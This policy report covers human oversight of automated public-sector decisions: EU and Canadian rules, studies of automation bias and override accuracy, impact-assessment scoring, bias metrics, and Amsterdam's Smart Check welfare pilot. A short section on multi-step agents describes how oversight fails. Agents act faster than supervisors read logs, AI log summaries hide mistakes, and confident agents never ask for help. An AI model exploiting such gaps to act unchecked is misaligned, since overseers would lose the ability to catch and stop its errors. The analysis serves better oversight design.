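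| A "meaningful review" rule like Washington State's | Probably not | Two minutes is too short to weigh all the evidence in most files |

The table applies each rule as if it covered the claim, although Washington's facial recognition law would not. Despite the "probably not" in the table, an EU agency could continue under a national law that authorises automated refusals and contains suitable protections, but it could not treat the official as the protection. In the UK, the stricter conditions would apply again if the files contained health data.

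Two minutes may be plenty for some claims. The EDPS distinguishes between confirming a simple classification and exercising judgment. An official can quickly see whether the name on a bank account matches the name on a claim, but deciding whether a couple live together as partners takes much longer. Two minutes is also only an average, so the official may spend longer on some claims than on others. If 150 claims take one minute each, 270 minutes remain for the other 50, or more than five minutes each. A regulator would need to see which claims got the extra time, and whether the official ever disagreed with the model.

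### Time, training and protection for staff

None of these laws and directives sets a minimum time per case, so managers are free to set targets, which can limit how many errors an official corrects. Suppose that accepting a recommendation takes one minute, while overriding it takes ten because the official has to find evidence and write down reasons. An official who must finish 200 claims in 420 minutes can override at most 24. If the model is wrong about 40, at least 16 people will wrongly lose their money even if the official recognises every mistake. The agency could fix this by lowering the target or by making officials write reasons for accepting recommendations as well.

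The AI Act requires training but doesn't specify the content. The EDPS gives some detail in practical advice, which it does not present as legal interpretation. Overseers should learn how the system works, what they are supposed to achieve, and which tools they can use to take back control. They should also practise on cases that the system got wrong, since research suggests that seeing failures during training reduces automation bias. In fraud work they should know which kind of error to watch for, because an official who has only been told to catch fraudsters may not see a wrongly refused claim as an error.

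In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them. Article 14's requirement that overseers interpret outputs correctly addresses this problem, but a regulator would have to decide how much training is enough.

Protection for staff who override a system is even less developed. Of the laws discussed here, the AI Act comes closest with its reference to "necessary support". Staff who follow a wrong recommendation can blame the model, but those who override a fraud warning take a personal risk, because there will be a record of who let the claim through if it proves fraudulent. The EDPS concludes that overseers can act freely only if they don't fear consequences from their employer.

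Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. The system formally had a human in the loop, because advisers had the authority to change a person's category. But advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

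The EDPS suggests several ways to make oversight more than a formality. An official can record a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation, which makes it easier to tell whether the recommendation changed the official's mind. A second official can check the first, or both can assess the case without knowing each other's answer. An agency that can't review every decision can check a sample, with more checks where the system is less certain. But sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself and protect people accordingly. A welfare office that took this advice could not count its official's 200 daily approvals as a safeguard unless it had evidence that this review worked.

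### Systems that take many steps

These rules are easiest to apply when a system produces one score and a person responds to it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task in many steps and chooses what to do next. In a welfare office, an agent might compare a claimant's tax and benefit records, notice a gap, write to the claimant, read the reply, judge it inadequate and draft a refusal, which an official then approves.

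The official has formally taken the decision, but if the agent sent its letter to an old address, the official may see only that the claimant failed to reply. The EDPS makes the same point about simpler recommendation systems, whose outputs often rest on intermediate steps and decisions that the user did not make. To review the last step properly, the official would have to check the earlier ones, which takes far longer than two minutes.

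Canada's older wording about "intervention points" suits agents better than a rule that covers only the final decision. A department could place an intervention point before any step that is hard to reverse or that affects every later step, such as treating silence as an admission. The power to stop a system under Article 14 is also useful, but only if someone is watching at the time. If an agent sends 500 letters an hour and the supervisor checks the log once a day, thousands of people can receive letters before the supervisor knows to stop it.

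Agents could also request human help. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert an official when a case is unclear, such as when income records conflict with the claimant's declaration, and hand over control if necessary. But it warns that systems are often poor at detecting when they are likely to be wrong. An agent that misreads a payslip with high confidence won't alert the official.

Agencies may want to have another AI system read the logs and summarise them for the official. An official who reads only the summary will miss any mistake that the second system has missed. The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux under which organisations would disclose whether their human oversight itself relies on AI and, if so, which data and methods it uses.

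## Do human overseers catch wrong decisions?

Human overseers catch some wrong decisions, but in most studies they miss many others and overturn some correct decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. At a minimum, a person should be able to take over when a system fails. It is harder to spot a wrong output while the system seems to be working normally, and harder still for a person and a system to do better together than either would alone. Laws that require human oversight mostly assume that people can at least spot wrong outputs.

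There is little evidence from real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a large experiment on hiring and lending to test whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

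The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. For the hiring scenario, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and they chose how much to pay back. Unlike a real employer or bank, the researchers therefore knew how every applicant would perform.

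The researchers then trained models to predict these results from an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out both. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* gives an accuracy of about 91–92% for the generic models and 84.5% for the fair ones. Both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

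Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, and the professionals could ignore it. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

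The professionals mostly ignored the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic one about equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more.

The AI still affected who got chosen. Without it, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man, and professionals were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report makes the more cautious claim that the generic AI reduced the bias against men overall and that the reversal was clearest among male professionals.

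Nationality bias was harder to reduce. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it were as biased against Italians as those who worked alone.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance lowered the professionals' returns. Lenders with the generic AI got back an average of 109.8 points for every 100 they lent, about the same as those without AI (109.1). If they had always followed its recommendations, they would have got back 119.8. Always following the fair AI would have returned 114.9. Lenders would therefore have earned the most by following the generic AI, which discriminated, even though oversight is supposed to prevent this.

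Real employers can create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

An agency could not have discovered these problems by asking its staff. The professionals did not rate the generic AI as less fair than the fair one, even though the researchers had told them how each worked. How much people said they relied on the AI also did not predict how often they followed it.

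The experiment has several limitations. Participants earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. The models were simple, and the professionals saw only the few facts the AI used, so they had no other evidence to help them spot its mistakes. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that it could lead them to discriminate. Most real overseers get no such warning, so they might find discrimination even harder to detect.

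### Radiologists, cadets and judges

Experienced professionals can follow bad advice even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each image a category on a standard scale, with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

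When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise reduced the problem but did not remove it. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and the researchers chose the error rate, so these figures do not measure how often radiologists miss errors in practice.

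In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants interpreted images and could change their answers after seeing feedback from an AI. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates don't measure how often participants overlooked something that the AI had also missed.

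In both studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. That may be why wrong advice swayed them less than it swayed the radiologists, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real bail decisions in a US city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the paper develops statistical methods to deal with this gap.

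*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and that their overrides improved both accuracy and fairness. Human review can therefore work, but an average across all judges would hide the few who do it well.

Green also mentions a success in Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the erroneous scores for calls about child neglect. Staff knew things about the calls that the scores left out, which may have helped. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such extra information.

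### Why reviewers miss errors

The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, namely that a system will only encounter the conditions it was designed for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.

Seven of the assumptions concern how people and machines work together. Agencies wrongly assume that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority and tools to override it. They also assume that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a faulty system. The last three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

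Most of these assumptions fail for one of four reasons, which call for different remedies.

**Automation bias** can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, as the radiologists did, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An official using a fraud model might refuse an honest claimant the model flagged or pay a dishonest one it missed. Officials are more likely to defer when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

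Explanations do not reliably help overseers catch wrong decisions. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When an AI system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

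A better AI system can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. People could then get worse results with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one. For example, a benefits official who has agreed with the last 200 recommendations may see little reason to read the next file closely.

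Reviewers can also reject good advice because it conflicts with their own views. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' stated preferences about applicants influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it. Green cites evidence that US judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Encouraging such reviewers to question the AI more often would give their biases more influence.

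Some reviewers may see an error and still let it through because they lack the time or authority to stop it. The EDPS says that Robodebt's managers set targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy. It also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The supplier relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

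A recommendation can also change how risky a decision feels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on a machine's advice may expect less blame if that person later commits a crime.

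**Loss of skill.** In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that are hardest to automate and gives them less practice. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots could not respond effectively. There is much less evidence on skill loss in benefits and hiring. An official who reads only the claims a model has flagged might gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like. Short experiments can't measure this, so a successful trial before launch can't rule it out.

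### When does review reduce errors?

Whether review helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many they introduce. The figures in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose a system recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims and is wrong about 5% of them. Without review, 50 people wrongly lose their money. Now suppose an official checks every claim and overturns 60% of the wrong recommendations (the detection rate) and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones (the false-override rate). The official corrects 30 errors and leaves 20, but adds 19 by overturning 2% of the 950 right recommendations. That makes 39 errors in total, so review has removed only 11 of the original 50, or 22%, despite a detection rate of 60%.

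The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Detection rate | False-override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 200 | 60% | 4% | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 6 | About 20 | About 24 |

With a 5% error rate, 19 recommendations are right for every one that is wrong. Review therefore reduces errors only if the share of wrong recommendations the official catches is more than 19 times the share of right ones the official overturns. An official who catches 60% of the wrong recommendations can overturn no more than about 3.2% of the right ones. An official who catches only 20%, roughly like the least experienced radiologists, can overturn no more than about 1%.

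The same official's review can reduce or increase errors, depending on how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong about 200 claims, review nearly halves the errors, even if the official wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions. If it is wrong about only ten, review more than doubles the errors, even if the official wrongly overrides 2%.

The total also counts all errors equally. In the table's second row, the official restores money to 30 people who were entitled to it and pays 38 who were not. Errors rise from 50 to 58, but an agency could still prefer this result if it considered a wrongful refusal at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment. That weighting seems reasonable when a claimant depends on the money for food or rent.

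Agencies can't judge review by how often officials agree with the system. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. In the example, where the system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, an official who agreed with 95% of recommendations might have overturned exactly those 50, leaving no errors. An official who overturned 50 claims at random would have the same agreement rate but leave about 95 errors, because they would miss most of the wrong decisions and reverse mostly correct ones.

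### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green argues that human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should not use. An agency can answer complaints about a biased or inaccurate algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that person rarely catches the errors, the public gets false reassurance and the agency has less reason to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

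Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen or sold a system with a known problem.

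Courts have also relied on oversight in a way that Green considers contradictory. Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

Green concludes that an agency should have to prove in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its staff can oversee it, rather than remove the human reviewer and let the algorithm decide alone. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For others, the agency would test the algorithm with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. It would publish the results and could go ahead only if the public or an elected body approved.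 After launch, it would monitor how staff used the algorithm.

A welfare department could run such a test on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that this kind of test is feasible, and an employer who saw the results might well have decided not to rely on staff to correct the generic AI.

Green proposes the full process but reports no trial of it. One part has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Public review could become a formality if councillors lack the expertise to question an agency's evidence, and it would also delay useful systems. Even so, it would require the people who choose a system to defend their choice, which a rule about the final reviewer does not do.

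Better review would not fully answer Green's objection. An official who checked Robodebt's arithmetic perfectly would still have confirmed thousands of unlawful debts. Green also accepts that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because the system's supporters could point out that it makes few mistakes.

### What if the system is more accurate than its reviewer?

Others object that human overrides can make an accurate system worse. The bail study supports this, since most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. A government that insists on human review might then be accepting more errors to keep a person involved.

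This objection is strong when the only aim is accurate prediction and the reviewer has no information that the system lacks. It is weaker when the decision has other aims. For example, the Joint Research Centre's generic AI was more accurate than the fair one, but it used gender and nationality, so an employer could be right not to follow it even if that meant hiring slightly slower workers. An accurate system can also be wrong in a case where it lacks an important fact, such as a claimant's recent separation from a partner. A reviewer who has such information should be able to override the system.

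Gaudeul and colleagues therefore suggest limiting overrides to factors that only people can judge, and reviewing overrides for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested none of these ideas. Allegheny County already requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. The requirement could prevent careless overrides, but the extra work could discourage good ones.

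Override statistics are more useful when an agency knows which overrides were right. To find out, the agency could have a second official do blind checks, then compare results between officials and between groups of claimants. If a few officials consistently improved on the system, as some judges did, the agency could send them the difficult cases.

An agency could plant test cases with known answers to check whether officials accept errors, which rechecking overrides does not reveal. The EDPS describes similar software in airports that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their detection rate. The EDPS recommends the approach for automated decisions but cites no trial in benefits, hiring or lending.

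Planted cases would need to be realistic, or officials would learn to recognise them. An agency would also need many of them to estimate each official's detection rate. If an official catches 12 out of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The agency could get a more precise estimate for a whole office by combining its officials' results, though this would hide differences between them.

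These measurements need to continue after launch, because staff and systems change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

### Changing how people review

Researchers have tested changes to the review itself more often than changes to the institutions around it. The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own decision first, and Green cites experiments in which this improved the results of people working with algorithms. This approach takes more time because the reviewer has to assess every case from the beginning.

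Another option is for the system to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinical cases. Participants assessed three cases alone and six with AI input, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see all of the AI's predictions or only some. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but participants missed more of the conditions that patients actually had. In a fraud office, the equivalent would be wrongly refusing fewer honest claimants but missing more fraud.

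Explanations may work better when they concern fairness. In a simulation of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that such explanations made people's decisions fairer. This is encouraging after the Joint Research Centre found that telling professionals an AI could lead them to discriminate did not make them follow it less. But parole boards, like welfare offices, have heavy caseloads and managers with their own priorities, and a simulation can't show whether the benefit would persist under those conditions.

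## What is tested before and after a system is used?

Human review is more useful when a system is often wrong, so an agency needs to know how often its system errs. Governments promise testing in their strategies, but they use the word for four different activities.

| Activity | Question | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom could the system harm, how badly, and what protection do they need? | The agency that plans to use it |
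| Accuracy and bias tests | How often is the system wrong, and for which groups? | The developer or the agency's analysts, sometimes with outside auditors |
| Monitoring in use | Does the system still work on real cases as people and rules change? | The agency |
| Evaluation of general AI models | What can the model do, and could someone use it to cause serious harm? | A safety institute or the model's developer |

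A system can do well in one of these checks and badly in another. Programmers who tested Robodebt's averaging would have found that the sums were correct, but officials would have struggled to name the law that allowed it, as an impact assessment might have required.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments carry out impact assessments with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce that risk. Officials complete it when they start designing a system and again before launch, to check that the answers describe what they built. The department publishes the second version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

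Each answer about risk adds points, up to a total of 169. The table shows the scores for an invented system that rates applications for a disability benefit and sends the riskiest to an officer for extra checks.

| Risk area | What officials describe | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, people served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
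| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs or learns in use | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, quality | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 93 |

The invented system scored 93 points, or 55% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26–50%, Level III covers 51–75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above 75%.

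The mitigation answers, worth up to 77 points, can lower the impact score. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. With 61 mitigation points, the invented system stays at 93 and Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 79, or 47%, which puts it at Level II.

The level determines what the department must do next:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
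|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

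These duties come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025. The draft amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept most of them but extended notice to Level I and required a senior official's approval at Levels I and II. The adopted amendment does not follow the draft exactly. According to the 2026 guide, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

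For the invented system, one more mitigation point would therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. Rewarding a department for taking precautions is reasonable, but because the department scores itself, a sharp cut-off gives it a reason to look for one more point.

The rule for unknown answers is also odd. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. If officials did not know the answers to three risk questions that should have added three points each, the raw score would fall from 93 to 84, just under 50%, and the system would reach Level II without the mitigation deduction. The second assessment should correct this if officials have found the answers by then.

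### What departments publish

People outside the government cannot easily tell how many systems have gone through this process. Departments publish their assessments one at a time on the Open Government Portal, including one in November 2025 for a model that helps decide applications to extend study permits. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, which lists milestones up to November 2025, includes no running total.

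The federal AI register gives only a rough idea of how many assessments departments must complete. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 institutions in the register, 86% of them for internal use. Some of these internal systems may have no part in decisions about people, but a tool that only staff use can still influence someone's claim.

The published assessments lead to different requirements. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload. The tool's raw score of 30 put it at Level I, so the directive did not require a peer review or a notice to claimants.

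The immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications. The model can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone, and officers make all final decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the system's impact assessment and its peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency.

The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". They liked that it used a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that a person can follow, but suggested trying more complex models as well. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers also supported retraining the model every three months. They focused much more on how the department had built the model than on how officers made decisions.

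The assessment contains little explanation, because only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long answer. The department reported that it had procedures for testing for bias, but much of the documentation is not public, so a visa applicant can't necessarily learn what the tests found.

The department placed the system at Level II overall but rated its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the model only sorts and approves. Das and colleagues compared this with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that another refusal would harm future applications. Others compared waits of 270 days or more. These posts suggest that waiting itself can be a hardship, and a system that decides which applications need a closer look can affect who waits. The posts don't show that the model caused any refusal or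 delay, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants.

### Two measures of bias

A bias test compares a system's errors across groups. The analyst needs cases with known outcomes and must choose which errors to compare. For a fraud model, one common measure is the false-positive rate, the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags. Another is precision, the share of flagged people whose claims contain a serious error.

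Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups and detects 80% of the serious errors in both. Group A has 200 such errors and Group B has 50, perhaps because people in Group A have irregular earnings that are harder to report. The last two columns show two ways of treating Group B.

| | Group A | Group B with an equal false-positive rate | Group B with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
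| Claims with a serious error | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 950 | 950 |
| Errors flagged | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 95 | 20 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% | 67% |

With equal false-positive rates, someone with a correct claim has a 10% chance of being flagged in either group, but 70% of flags in Group B are wrong, compared with 33% in Group A. If the agency requires equal precision instead, people with correct claims are almost five times as likely to be investigated in Group A as in Group B.

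Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on how well the model detects them, so better software would not remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of claims with errors, *t* the share of those errors that the model catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher share of errors has higher precision, unless the model never flags a correct claim. An agency could give both groups the same precision and false-positive rate by letting *t* differ, but in this example it would have to miss 166 of Group A's 200 errors.

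A government therefore has to choose between the two measures. If an investigation means home visits and frozen payments, there is a good case for giving everyone with a correct claim the same chance of avoiding one. If a flag leads only to a phone call, it may matter more that officials can trust it equally for every group. Statisticians can calculate the effects of each choice, but they have no technical reason to prefer one. They also may not know the true error rates, because past investigators may have looked harder at Group A, which neither measure would reveal.

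### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government faced this choice with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model together with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the Pulitzer Center's reprint of their main article.

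Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with real errors. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

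The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

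Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

These precautions did not remove a weakness in the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgment.

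The city measured fairness by how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group. This differs slightly from the false-positive rate, which is a share of only the people with correct applications. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

#### Bias before and after correction

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from roughly the previous year. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. The gap was wider among applicants who should not have been flagged, where the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones. But when the model did flag someone, it was wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%).

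The system was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and errors, so the retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

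The correction widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as expected from the arithmetic. Full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared even worse by comparison, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting for one characteristic could also hide bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

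#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

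The published accounts differ on how the pilot worked. According to the main article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. In its methodology, Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers depends on a comparison with their earlier performance.

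Lighthouse Reports thinks the city flagged too many people because it had set the threshold too low, which would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be due to chance. As an illustration, suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men and 14.6% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. Even if the model wrongly flagged both groups at the same rate in the long run, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in eight. A pilot of this size can therefore detect signs of possible bias more easily than it can measure the bias.

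In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### Did the testing succeed?

The testing can reasonably count as a success because it stopped the system. The city decided in advance to check whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers, found that it was neither, and abandoned it before it had scored more than about 1,600 people. Australian officials, by contrast, received legal advice in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful and went ahead with Robodebt anyway.

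Some of those involved think the city ended the pilot too early. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

De Zwart says the city used every recommended tool and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". He argues that nobody should judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, objects that the council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, although deciding what counts as bias is a political question.

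The evidence supports the first view on the narrower question of whether testing can stop a faulty system. But the early tests alone would not have stopped Smart Check, because the corrected model looked fair and accurate until the city used it on new applications. The critics' main objection does not depend on the pilot, since de Zwart and the Participation Council would have opposed using the model to score welfare applicants even if it had worked perfectly.

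### Monitoring in use

An agency that stops testing at launch can miss changes like the one in Amsterdam. Applicants' circumstances change, legislators alter the rules, and staff learn to use a system differently. In its 2024 draft, the Government of Canada proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. An increase in overrides for one group could be an early sign that a model has started to treat that group differently.

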